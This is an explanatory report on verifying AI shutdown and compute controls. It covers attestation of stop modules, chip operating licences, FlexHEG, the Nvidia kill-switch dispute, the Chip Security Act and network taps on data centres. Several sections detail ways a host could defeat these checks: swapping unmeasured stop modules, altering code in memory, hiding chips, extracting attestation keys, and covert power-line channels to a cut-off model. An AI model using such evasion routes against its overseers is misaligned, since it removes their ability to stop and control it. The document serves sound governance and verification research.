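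Philippe and colleagues used patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a hood as stand-ins for warheads. The matching pattern gave counts consistent with chance. Three of the four altered patterns failed by a wide margin, including one that differed by a single added steel cube. The result for the fourth, which had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was less clear, because a genuine object would produce such a deviation about 1.3% of the time. The researchers suggested a stricter limit or repeated tests for such cases.

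Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique* (2016) called the experiment the first experimental demonstration of a physical zero-knowledge proof. It tested only the principle, using one neutron energy, one viewing angle and objects that contained no nuclear material. The method proves only that the objects match, so if the reference warhead is a fake, every identical fake will pass.

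### New work in 2026, and choosing devices by lot

Research has continued even though no pending treaty would use it. Kowitt and colleagues report that a 2025 study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy combined a zero-knowledge protocol with deep learning. Their own device has no digital processor, software or memory. It consists of about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or test separately. The raw detector signals, which might contain secrets, pass through only 15 of these parts.

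The device sends neutrons through an object and times their arrival. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the arrival time shows their energy, and each isotope absorbs neutrons at particular energies. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two short periods, one for energies at which uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one for energies at which it does not.

The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. The team also put a sheet of enriched uranium in the beam, whose thickness the inspector would not know, so that even these two numbers would not reveal what the object contained. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) had shown that with such a filter an inspector can at most work out the combined contents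 of the object and the filter.

These results are promising, but the task was fairly easy because the samples were flat sheets at opposite extremes of enrichment. The neutron source was also unstable, and the six-sigma figure comes from the two days when it was stable. The team has not yet tested plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. They acknowledge that someone could tamper with a part before delivery, and both sides would have to check the detector, cables and power supply as well as the circuit.

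To protect the host from a rigged device, Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply several identical copies. The host takes apart all but two, and the inspection uses the remaining pair interchangeably. With n copies, they give the chance of a malicious substitution going unnoticed as:

p = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

With ten copies this is about 2%, and with 20 it is about 0.5%. The formula applies if the inspector has rigged two copies and needs the host to spare both. If one rigged copy is enough, the chance that the host spares it is 2/n, which is 20% with ten copies and 10% with 20. Using the two survivors interchangeably might expose a copy that gives false results, because it would disagree with the other, but not one that gives correct results while secretly storing data. A cautious host would therefore want many more copies than the first formula implies.

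The draw also works only if taking a copy apart would reveal the alteration, which is realistic for 500 large parts. A draw can protect the inspector too when the host supplies the equipment, as with the bubble detectors that the inspector takes home. In both cases, one side examines equipment that has never been near a secret, so no used device has to leave the site.

### Checking shutdown code without seeing the model

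An inspector at an AI company wants to confirm that nobody has altered the code that carries out a shutdown or the monitoring that triggers one. The company will want to hide its model weights, its users' conversations and its security details. An information barrier could, in principle, compare the running code with an approved version and turn on a green light if the two match.

This would be unnecessary for some of the code, because a company can show it to an inspector under a confidentiality agreement, whereas a nuclear-armed state cannot legally show its warhead designs to most other countries. Norway and the United Kingdom advise states to ask why each piece of information is classified, because disclosing some of it may make inspections easier. A company could ask why each part of its code is secret. The program that opens a power relay probably contains little of value to a competitor,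 but the rules that a monitor uses to spot an attack would help an attacker avoid detection. Baker notes that companies may object to having inspectors near sensitive equipment at all, but that states accepted this risk in nuclear inspections.

Comparing two pieces of software is also easier than comparing two warheads. An inspector can use a digital fingerprint, like the one that would protect camera recordings. Identical files always give the same fingerprint, so there is no random variation to allow for, and nobody can work out the code from the fingerprint. It is also easier to find a trusted template, because the inspector can watch a successful shutdown test and record the fingerprint of the code that carried it out.

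The drawback is that the match has to be exact. A warhead test can allow for small manufacturing differences, but correcting a spelling mistake in a program changes its fingerprint completely. The inspector would have to approve every update, so it would help to keep the shutdown code small and separate from the software that serves the model.

The greater weakness is that a fingerprint has to come from a computer the host controls. The host can't stop a warhead from giving off radiation, but software has no comparable physical signature. A server's power use and heat roughly show its workload, not whether its shutdown code is intact. A dishonest host could therefore run one program and report the fingerprint of another. Zero-knowledge proofs do not solve this by themselves, because they could show that a hidden file has certain properties but not that the servers are running that file.

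The inspector therefore needs a trustworthy device inside the data centre to report what is running, which brings back the conflict between certification and authentication. The AI chip itself could do this through remote attestation, by producing a signed report of the software it has loaded, but the inspector would then have to trust the chip. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that nobody knows how to inspect an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or how to prove that two such chips are identical. Taking some chips apart and using the rest would therefore be weak protection, because the chips in use might differ from those examined. They add that random checks may help if a cheat has to alter many chips, but not if one altered chip is enough.

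A simpler device placed beside the chips would be easier to trust. Harack and colleagues suggest putting verification hardware between groups of machines, so that the inspector does not have to trust the advanced chips. The controller for a power relay suits this approach especially well because it only has to recognise a valid shutdown command and open the relay, which should not require a modern processor. The company and the inspector could design it together, build 20 copies, take most of them apart and seal one of the rest in place.

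An inspector can also measure the relay's physical effect. A meter could turn on a green light if the power drawn by a group of racks fell below an agreed level within, say, ten seconds of the command. The company would be right to insist on a crude meter. Harack and colleagues warn that power readings taken a thousand times a second can reveal data from an AI model, but they consider it infeasible to extract the same data from aggregated readings. The seal and the fingerprint would have to cover the time between tests.

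The AI monitor is harder to check in this way because it has to read large amounts of text, often using another AI model, which no vintage processor could run. The company may also update it every week. An inspector could instead use the threshold test, supplying 20 simulated attacks that the company had never seen. A trusted system would run them and report only whether the monitor caught at least 18. The inspector would learn whether the monitor met the standard without learning its rules, much as a green light shows that plutonium is weapons-grade without giving its exact composition. But a company could leave the tested monitor running and switch off the one that watches its own staff's use of the model, so the inspector would also need evidence that all of the model's traffic passes through the tested monitor.

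## Attestation and operating licences built into AI chips

To show that all of a model's traffic passes through a monitor that an inspector has tested, a company has to prove which software its servers are running. Remote attestation is meant to provide that proof even if the company is dishonest. The chip itself computes a digital fingerprint of each program and signs the results with a key that the chip's owner cannot read, so the owner should be unable to alter or forge them.

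### How a chip reports what it is running

A digital signature needs two keys. The private key produces signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them but cannot produce new ones. Remote attestation uses such a pair in five steps:

1. The manufacturer fixes a private key inside the chip and keeps a record of the public key.
2. When the machine starts, a small built-in program computes the fingerprint of the next program, records it in protected storage and only then lets that program run. The next program does the same for the one after it. Engineers call this measuring the software.
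3. The inspector sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip signs the recorded fingerprints together with the challenge.
5. The inspector, or the manufacturer on the inspector's behalf, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values.

The challenge stops the host from sending an old report, because an old report contains the wrong number.

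*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) calls the second step a chain of trust. It begins with a root of trust, a component that nothing else checks. A root built into hardware is harder to tamper with than one in updatable software, but also harder to repair if someone finds a flaw. Either kind should be as small and simple as possible, for the same reason that Kütt and Glaser built their warhead detector around a home computer from the 1980s.

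In a common design, the protected storage holds a single running record, which changes each time a program loads:

new record = H(old record, fingerprint of the next program)

H is the function that computes fingerprints. Programs can add to the record but cannot reverse an earlier entry, so a program that loads third cannot hide that it loaded.

Many chips also have secure boot, which is easy to confuse with attestation. Secure boot blocks software that the manufacturer has not signed, but it sends no report. The manufacturer, not the inspector, also decides which software is allowed. If the manufacturer has signed two versions of a program, one with a working shutdown function and an older one without, secure boot will load either. Attestation lets an inspector tell them apart.

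A match is useful only if somebody trustworthy has read the approved code. Ruiloba Portilla describes three ways to arrange this: an independent auditor reads the code, several of the company's own reviewers sign off on it, or trusted software reviews it in a protected part of a processor. An independent audit is slow and would not work for everything an AI company runs, but it should be practical for a shutdown program, which can be short and rarely needs to change.

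### A replaced stop module

Suppose a server loads four programs in order. The third is a stop module, which ends the computation when it receives a valid stop command. In March, an inspector watches it work and records the four fingerprints. In April, the company replaces the stop module with one that acknowledges the command and does nothing, then restarts the server. The inspector sends a new challenge and gets the following result. (Real fingerprints are much longer, typically 64 characters.)

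| Program | Approved in March | Reported in April |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up code | 41c7 | 41c7 |
| Operating system | 9e02 | 9e02 |
| Stop module | 5bd8 | c316 |
| Serving software | 77f4 | 77f4 |

The report exposes the replacement, even though the new module would still acknowledge a stop command as normal. But a harmless fix would also change the fingerprint, so the company would need to get new versions approved before installing them. Otherwise inspectors might get used to ignoring mismatches.

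The same company could disable the shutdown in other ways that the report would miss.

| What the company does | Does the report expose it? | What would |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a measured stop module and restarts the server | Yes | The report is enough |
| Replaces a stop module that the chain does not measure | No | Extending the chain to cover it |
| Keeps the module but changes its list of servers to stop | Only if the chain measures the list | Measuring the settings, or a shutdown test |
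| Alters the module in memory after start-up | No | A new measurement while the server is running |
| Runs the model on a server that never reports | No | An independent count of the chips |

The chain can end before it reaches the stop module. A company could truthfully report that a server had started with approved basic software, even though the stop module was an ordinary program that loaded later and that nobody measured. Ruiloba Portilla notes that the chain can extend through the operating system to individual applications, so an inspector should check where it ends before checking whether the fingerprints match.

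Changes after start-up are harder to catch. The challenge makes them easy to overlook because the chip responds with a newly signed report, but the fingerprints in it date from when the programs loaded. If a server has run for 60 days without a restart, the fingerprints are 60 days old. Requesting a report every minute would quickly reveal a restart with different software, but not a change to the program already in memory. Some processors can begin a new chain of measurements without restarting, which would help, though an inspector would still have measurements only from separate moments.

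An inspector also cannot tell from the chips' reports whether other chips are going unreported. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and registers 9,900 of them. All 9,900 could pass every check while a copy of the model ran on the other 100. Sales records would help, because the manufacturer knows how many chips it shipped, but chips change hands. According to Ruiloba Portilla, researchers have not yet settled how to give chips identities that are hard to fake, and inspectors would need cameras and site visits to follow even a random sample of chips from factory to disposal.

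### What chips can already report

Chips with the basic technology are already on sale. According to Aarne, platform attestation is an existing feature of processors, AI chips and network chips, and it can prove to an outsider that a device is, for example, a real Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. In May 2026, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available, a free service that monitors the health of large groups of AI chips and validates their integrity (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026).

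An inspector can know that a chip is genuine and up to date without knowing whether the stop module is in place. Confidential computing comes closer to showing this by creating a protected area inside a processor, called a trusted execution environment, which other software on the same machine cannot read or change. The chip can then attest to the code inside that area. Some versions protect a single application, while others protect a whole virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that a cloud customer rents.

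Cloud companies offer confidential computing so that customers don't have to trust them with their data. In a shutdown inspection, the inspector would take the customer's place. A company could put its serving software, monitor and stop module in one protected area, and the approved serving software could refuse to answer any request that the monitor had not seen. If all the fingerprints matched, the inspector would have good evidence that the tested monitor was connected to the traffic on that machine, without seeing the model or any conversations. This could also work for models that only the company's staff can use, like the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders currently have very few ways to check the safeguards on such models.

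Confidential computing could also make it harder to shut down a particular model. If a regulator ordered a cloud company to stop the model, the company might be unable to see which of its customers' protected machines were running it. The company could still switch off any machine, but it might have to rely on the developer to identify the right ones.

Much of the software for this use does not exist. Ruiloba Portilla reports that chips lack the firmware to attest to the properties of an AI workload, that the security requirements are unusually high and that the extra cost may be prohibitive at scale. Different makers' systems also have no common protocol, so an inspector at a site with processors from three companies might have to interpret three kinds of report. Under one proposal, auditors would test a model inside a protected area and issue a certificate, which users could request with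 every answer. The certificate could also cover the stop module. But the company would have to run all its answers through protected areas, and the scheme works poorly for models that change often.

Aarne's proposal for a whole data centre combines chips' reports on their own software with cameras and entry controls. This would let companies prove continuously that they were complying with security rules. The cameras are needed in addition to the reports because the companies being checked own the chips.

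### When the host owns the machine

In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a machine could break the guarantees of some of the secure processors that confidential computing relies on. This is worrying but often tolerable for cloud customers, who mainly fear intruders arriving over the network. A host under inspection, however, always has physical access, because it bought the machine and keeps it in its own building. It can also examine the machine for as long as it likes.

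The private key inside the chip matters most, because anyone who extracts it can produce false attestation reports with valid signatures. An inspector would then see the approved fingerprints whatever the server was running, and would have no reason to look further. The manufacturer could withdraw its approval of the key, but only if somebody discovered the theft. Secure boot doesn't carry this risk because it needs only a public key, which is harmless to reveal as long as nobody can overwrite it.

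Attestation works best against people who don't have physical access to the chips. It should reliably catch an engineer who bypasses the stop module and forgets to restore it, provided the attestation chain covers the module and the server restarts. It is also useful against a remote intruder. On its own, it would be much weaker against a company that set out to deceive its regulator, and weaker still against a state with a good laboratory. Ruiloba Portilla warns that makers of the commercial versions typically do not design them to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

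This suggests combining attestation with seals. Attestation can detect the network changes that a seal misses, and an electronic seal should record anyone opening the machine to attack the chip. To cheat and still show an inspector an intact seal and a matching report, the host would have to defeat both, or alter the software in memory after start-up. But every repair gives technicians physical access to the chip, so the inspector would want a camera recording of the repair or would have to replace the chip's key afterwards.

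Even with good seals, the inspector has to trust whoever made the chip. Warhead detectors have the same authentication problem. An American regulator might accept Nvidia's assurance that a key belongs to a real chip and has never left it. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would probably not accept that assurance, and the American government would not accept one from a Chinese manufacturer.

### Chips that stop unless someone renews their permission

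A chip that needs an operating licence stops unless it receives permission to continue, whereas a stop command works only if it reaches the chip and the software there obeys it. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a "secure, governable" chip that would work only with a valid authorisation, according to Axios.

In a simple version, the chip holds the public key of a licensing authority. The authority signs a licence that identifies the chip and gives an expiry time. The chip checks the signature and runs until the licence expires, then stops unless a new one has arrived. The authority can therefore shut the chip down by not issuing a new licence. The host cannot keep the chip running by cutting its network connection, because a chip that receives no messages will still stop when its licence expires.

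A longer licence lets a chip keep working through a longer outage, but it also lets the chip run for longer after the authority has decided to stop it, because the chip cannot distinguish a refusal to renew from a failed connection. If licences last seven days and the authority renews them daily, an outage of up to six days would do no harm, but a host that ignored a stop order could keep running the chip for up to a week. With the one-minute messages that Nitzberg suggested, the chip would stop almost at once, but every other chip would also stop whenever the licensing system failed.

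A sensible design might combine an ordinary stop command with a licence that expires after several days. Companies would normally obey the command within minutes, and the licence would limit how long anyone could disobey it. A limit of several days would be slow for an emergency like the one at Hugging Face, but much better than no limit.

With a licence, the inspector must verify that the licence check is intact, instead of verifying an ordinary shutdown switch. This has some advantages. A host gains nothing by blocking messages or refusing to report, and the check can be small, fixed and the same in every chip. The chip does not need to hold a secret, since a public key is enough to recognise a valid licence. A cheat would have to alter the check in each chip separately, whereas one stolen attestation key might produce false reports until someone noticed.

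But if somebody does alter the check, the authority may not notice, because it hears nothing from a chip after withholding its licence, whether the chip has stopped or is still running. The inspector therefore still needs other evidence, such as the power use of a few chips whose licences the authority has deliberately let lapse. The authority's private key would also need very strong protection, because a thief who obtained it could license any chip indefinitely, as could a government that decided to stop enforcing the rules.

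Licences would also work only on chips that contained the check. Chips without it would run for as long as their owners could keep them working, and CNAS concluded that countries with access to the technology would have to coordinate to ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip had the check. If a company replaced a fifth of its chips each year with ones that had the check, only 40% of its chips would have it after two years. A simple licence doesn't distinguish between models either, so an authority that wanted to stop one model would have to stop all the work on the same chips or persuade the operator to move the other work to different chips.

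Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are a proposal to make the control more selective. James Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would place a second processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects and responds to tampering. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the AI chip and enforce rules that the parties had agreed on. The guarantees are flexible because the parties could update these rules. A rule might let the chip run only with a valid licence, or only while an approved stop module was loaded. Under the second rule, a host that removed the module would also stop its own model.

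FlexHEG would address two weaknesses of attestation, because the second processor would watch the chip after start-up and would act on what it found instead of only reporting it. An open design would let both sides examine it, but they would still have to confirm that each factory had followed it and that nobody had tampered with the enclosure. Flexibility adds another risk, since whoever can update the rules can weaken them. Ruiloba Portilla lists major technical challenges for tamper-proof chips that refuse forbidden work, along with the worry that someone could abuse them or use them to concentrate power.

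In the 1960s, the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with a similar control, coded locks called permissive action links. The crew holding the weapon cannot arm it without a code that somebody else holds. This shows that a government can separate possession of a dangerous machine from permission to use it. The comparison is less helpful on verification. The guards around a nuclear weapon want its lock to work, and a thief would have to get past them and then defeat the lock quickly. An AI chip's owner may want to remove the lock and would have years to try. The chip also runs all day and stops earning money as soon as a licence fails to arrive, whereas a nuclear weapon sits idle until someone needs the code.

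### Nvidia, China and the dispute over kill switches

Nvidia has opposed built-in kill switches. In 2025, some American lawmakers wanted more control over exported chips, while Chinese officials suspected that such control already existed. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese data centres to comply with American export rules. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reported that the regulator also demanded documents about the supposed backdoor.

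Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied to both governments in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and noted that hospitals use the chips in CT scanners and airports use them in air-traffic radar. His main historical example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design for encrypting telephone calls that gave officials a way to listen in. According to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025), he also argued that software that wipes a lost phone is acceptable because the user can turn it off and the maker can repair its flaws, neither of which is possible with a control fixed in hardware.

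A flaw in a chip's root of trust may be impossible to repair for the life of the chip. If one key could stop millions of chips, criminals and foreign governments would try very hard to get it. A designer could keep the permanent part small and put the rest in updatable software, but a host could alter that software more easily.

The medical scanners are a weaker objection, because a law could require licences only for chips in large AI data centres. Reber was also attacking controls that disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent", whereas the buyer could read about an operating licence in the contract, examine the design and know in advance when the chip would stop. Consent is harder to claim if every advanced chip has the control and the buyer has no alternative.

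As the comparison with phones shows, Nvidia considers a control safe if the user can turn it off. That is reasonable for a customer who fears outside interference. But an inspector wants assurance about the user, and a control that a company can turn off whenever it likes offers no protection against that company.

Nvidia denied to China that it had installed a backdoor, but like any chipmaker, it could not easily prove this, because nobody can yet inspect a chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it. Proving that a chip contains a working kill switch is about as hard. If American law required such a switch, Chinese buyers would have less reason to believe the denial, and other foreign buyers might choose chips without one, which would reduce the number of chips that a shutdown could reach.

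Nvidia has been more willing to let its chips report their location. In December 2025, it announced software that tracks where a customer's AI chips are, and stressed that the software contained no kill switch (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling*). On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool covers 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

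### The Chip Security Act

American legislators have also focused on chip location. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, and Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. The original cosponsors include Ted Lieu, who later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The Chip Security Act aims to stop people from smuggling chips to China, not to shut down AI systems.

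A verifier can check a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives one millisecond after the challenge was sent is at most about 100 km away by cable. The host can make the chip appear farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the distance allows. The method works only if the chip's private key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

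Voltgrid News cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, although it might not distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the Malaysian border. A shutdown inspector could not use these checks to detect whether a rack of chips had moved to an undeclared building in the same city.

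The Senate bill would require chips to have location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to assess further measures, including tamper prevention and workload verification (checking what a chip is computing). If it judged them appropriate, it could require them within another two years. These further measures are the ones that matter for shutdown, because an inspector who could verify workloads could check for the stop module. If the bill became law in December 2026, they might not be required until the end of 2029.

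A press report reposted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* concluded that the bill leaves open the possibility of remote kill switches. That seems a fair reading of its clause about unspecified future measures, but the bill does not require a kill switch or an operating licence.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip as possible ways to comply with the location rule. A company attestation is a statement by the company, not a signed report from a chip. If the final rules accept such statements, even this rule could take effect without adding anything to a chip.

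Opponents and supporters disagree about whether tracking is feasible and safe. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, the bill's leading Democrat in the House and a trained physicist, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. Nvidia did not comment, and nothing was in writing, but its later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that tracking could itself weaken the systems that use the chips. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location checks can protect privacy and would let the United States approve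 more exports, because officials would no longer have to choose between blocking sales and risking smuggling.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July, senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill along with two other bills on chip exports, according to a news item on the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) page. In November, The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) quoted a supporter who saw the White House as the remaining obstacle.

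Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the sponsors needed to include the bills in the defence package, which Congress could publish within days. Both chambers still have to vote on the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law.

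Operating licences are much less advanced. CNAS observed that versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attacks, while Barnett and colleagues found that such controls lacked working prototypes. These findings are probably compatible, because chips already contain many of the necessary parts, such as secure boot and protected keys, but nobody has shown that a complete licensing system can withstand an owner who wants to defeat it. Nvidia's closest product, Fleet Intelligence, can report on a chip but not stop it.

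## Monitoring the connections of an existing data centre

Companies already own millions of AI chips that contain no licence check, and replacing them would take years. An inspector could instead record what passes through the cables that connect the chips to the outside world, much as American inspectors at Votkinsk watched the factory gate instead of the factory floor. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes a system of this kind that needs no new AI chips and no digital device that both sides trust.

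Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation. The 2026 working paper is an unfinished draft, and specialists are invited to find its mistakes. It is meant for rival states, such as the United States and China. Its worst-case assumptions are that the host's government may be colluding with all its companies to break the rules, and that the inspectors may be trying to steal model weights. A regulator checking a company would face milder versions of both problems and could probably leave out some of the precautions.

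### What the taps record

A network tap is an ordinary device that copies the traffic on a cable, usually without interrupting it. Cankaya notes that the Frankfurt stock exchange's operator uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic, and that about 100 American telecoms providers have a tap for lawful wiretaps. A tap used for verification has the unusual requirement of satisfying two parties who distrust each other.

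Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in a monitored data centre. The system would handle it as follows:

1. The question reaches a group of AI servers through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves through the same cable. The tap sees both as part of one stream, mixed with file transfers and engineers' remote logins.
2. The tap cuts the stream into pieces and computes a digital fingerprint of each piece, without trying to interpret it.
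3. The tap sends out only the fingerprints. The host and the inspector receive identical copies, and both store them.
4. The host keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes an index of what the fingerprints represent.
5. At any later time, the inspector can pick fingerprints at random, and the host must produce the matching traffic for examination inside the data centre.

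Cryptographers call a fingerprint used in this way a commitment, because the host can't rewrite the record once the inspector has the fingerprint. The host could still delete the traffic, or withhold it as Iran withheld its camera recordings, but under Cankaya's rules a missing piece counts as a failed check. The cost of storage should not be a serious excuse for missing records, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that recording what users send to a large model and what it answers adds about 0.01% to the cost of running the model.

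The tap would have fixed circuits and no software, so an attacker would have very little to exploit. It would also ignore the traffic between chips, which is far heavier. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a single tap on those inner connections could fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. Cankaya avoids tapping them by drawing the boundary around a few hundred chips at a time, so that the chips serving a model exchange data inside the boundary and only questions, answers, files and management traffic cross it. Training a large model takes many more chips working together, so an inspector would need either a much larger boundary or taps on the inner connections.

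### Re-running a sample

The examination takes place in an isolated room that could hold as few as three racks of computers. The host supplies the sampled traffic, the model weights and the settings. The computers run the model again on the recorded question and compare its answer with the recorded one. If the answers match, the inspector has good evidence that the declared model produced the recorded answer. Software can then check whether the model was on the approved list and whether the use was allowed.

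At least three sets of computers would do this work, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party, each from different suppliers. Their outputs must match before any result leaves the room. If nothing is wrong, the result could be just the list of fingerprints that passed. The model weights and customers' conversations never leave the data centre, even in encrypted form.

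This comparison requires AI chips to repeat a computation exactly, which they do not automatically do. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps four digits will add 0.4 to 1,000 and get 1,000, then add another 0.4 and still get 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. A model performs billions of such additions, and the differences can change a word in the answer.

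Cankaya proposes that the host avoid operations whose order depends on chance and record everything else that affects rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment while a model is serving users, so the extra log is small. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition on Qwen3 4B, a small model, using a program that imitates the original chips' arithmetic.

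That program is a proof of concept and has not been optimised for speed. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warned that fully imitating an AI chip could cost around 10,000 times as much as using one. Cankaya's program only has to reproduce the rounding, and the design also lets the inspector re-run the sample on ordinary, untrusted AI chips. Those chips would receive the question but not the recorded answer, so a rigged chip could not copy it instead of computing its own. A small, trusted computer would compare the two answers.

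Another 2026 proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, measures how well a permitted computation predicts each word of the recorded answer, so it does not depend on a perfect match. The better the prediction, the less room the answer has for hidden results from some other computation.

Sampling keeps the work manageable. If a share *p* of the records would fail a check, and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

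P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Setting this to 95% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/n. If 3,000 checks all pass, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records were bad. With 10,000 checks, the limit is 0.03%. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one. But as with seals, sampling works badly when even one violation matters. If the host hides one bad record among a million, 3,000 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

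In the longer term, zero-knowledge proofs might replace the isolated room, because the host could prove that an answer came from the declared model without giving the inspector's computers access to any secret data. Cankaya cites a test in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 100 chips, or 0.05% of a data centre with 200,000, could complete about 10,700 proofs a day, which is enough for the 0.03% limit. Cankaya treats this as the backup plan, mainly because nobody has worked out how to reproduce the chips' exact rounding inside such a proof.

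### Guards instead of trusted chips

Cankaya sees little hope of building an AI chip that both sides could trust, given how long nuclear researchers struggled with far simpler devices. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore proposes that each side rely on its own computers and that the two check each other.

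The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones with no digital logic. An optical splitter, for example, is made of fused glass fibres that either side can examine under a microscope. One splitter sends the host a copy of everything that leaves the inspector's tap. The host computes the same fingerprints from its own record of the traffic and can see at once if the tap has sent anything else. The host's equipment also receives and retransmits the signal, so that the tap can't hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. Another splitter lets the inspector's device confirm that the host forwarded the fingerprints unchanged.

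None of this helps if traffic bypasses the tap. Cankaya assumes that the monitored servers have no other connection, and Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* relies on physical monitoring of the facility to ensure this. The inspector would continuously monitor the perimeter, the taps' cabling, who enters and which devices they touch. Sensors would trigger an alarm if the servers emitted suspicious radio signals or sounds. Random inspections would cover the optical parts, the origin of each device and any seals.

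Seals and cameras are useful extra layers in this scheme, but Cankaya writes that full protection against tampering by a highly capable opponent is a problem "unlikely to be solved in the near future (if ever)". Johnston's results support that caution. Guards are a reasonable substitute because they can notice someone working on a cable while it happens, whereas an inspector who finds an intact seal a month later has to consider whether someone defeated it. But guards can take bribes or spy on the host, so Cankaya suggests teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

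Guards can't see a signal that leaks out through the power line. Cankaya thinks that keeping such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. That limit would protect model weights well, because at one kilobit per second, a model with 70 billion two-byte weights would take about 35 years to transmit. But the same channel could carry about 125 characters of text per second, which is faster than anyone reads. A host could therefore secretly keep talking to a model it had supposedly cut off, or send instructions to an agent.

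### What the record would show about a shutdown

Cankaya designed the system to check what AI chips are used for and does not discuss shutdown orders. The last column of this table is therefore an inference from the design.

| Question | What Cankaya claims or assumes | What follows for a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Did the traffic stop? | The inspector would notice if fingerprints stopped arriving | The record can date the end of the traffic, if the tap is still working |
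| Is there a second connection? | There is none, because guards, sensors and inspections prevent it | The taps cannot establish coverage by themselves |
| Did the declared monitor run? | Re-running can confirm which approved model and surrounding software produced an answer | It can confirm the monitor too, if the monitor leaves a result in the record |
| Is the model still loaded? | Filling a machine's memory with random data can show that nothing else is there | It could confirm that the model has gone, at least from those machines |

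The record would be most useful for showing when traffic stopped. During the Fable 5 shutdown, Willison could time the cutoff only for his own account. Taps on every group of servers running the model would have timed it for all customers, whichever cloud they used, and for Anthropic's own staff, because everyone's requests have to cross the boundary. If a company cut off a whole group of servers, the inspector would see the fingerprints stop, without having to re-run anything.

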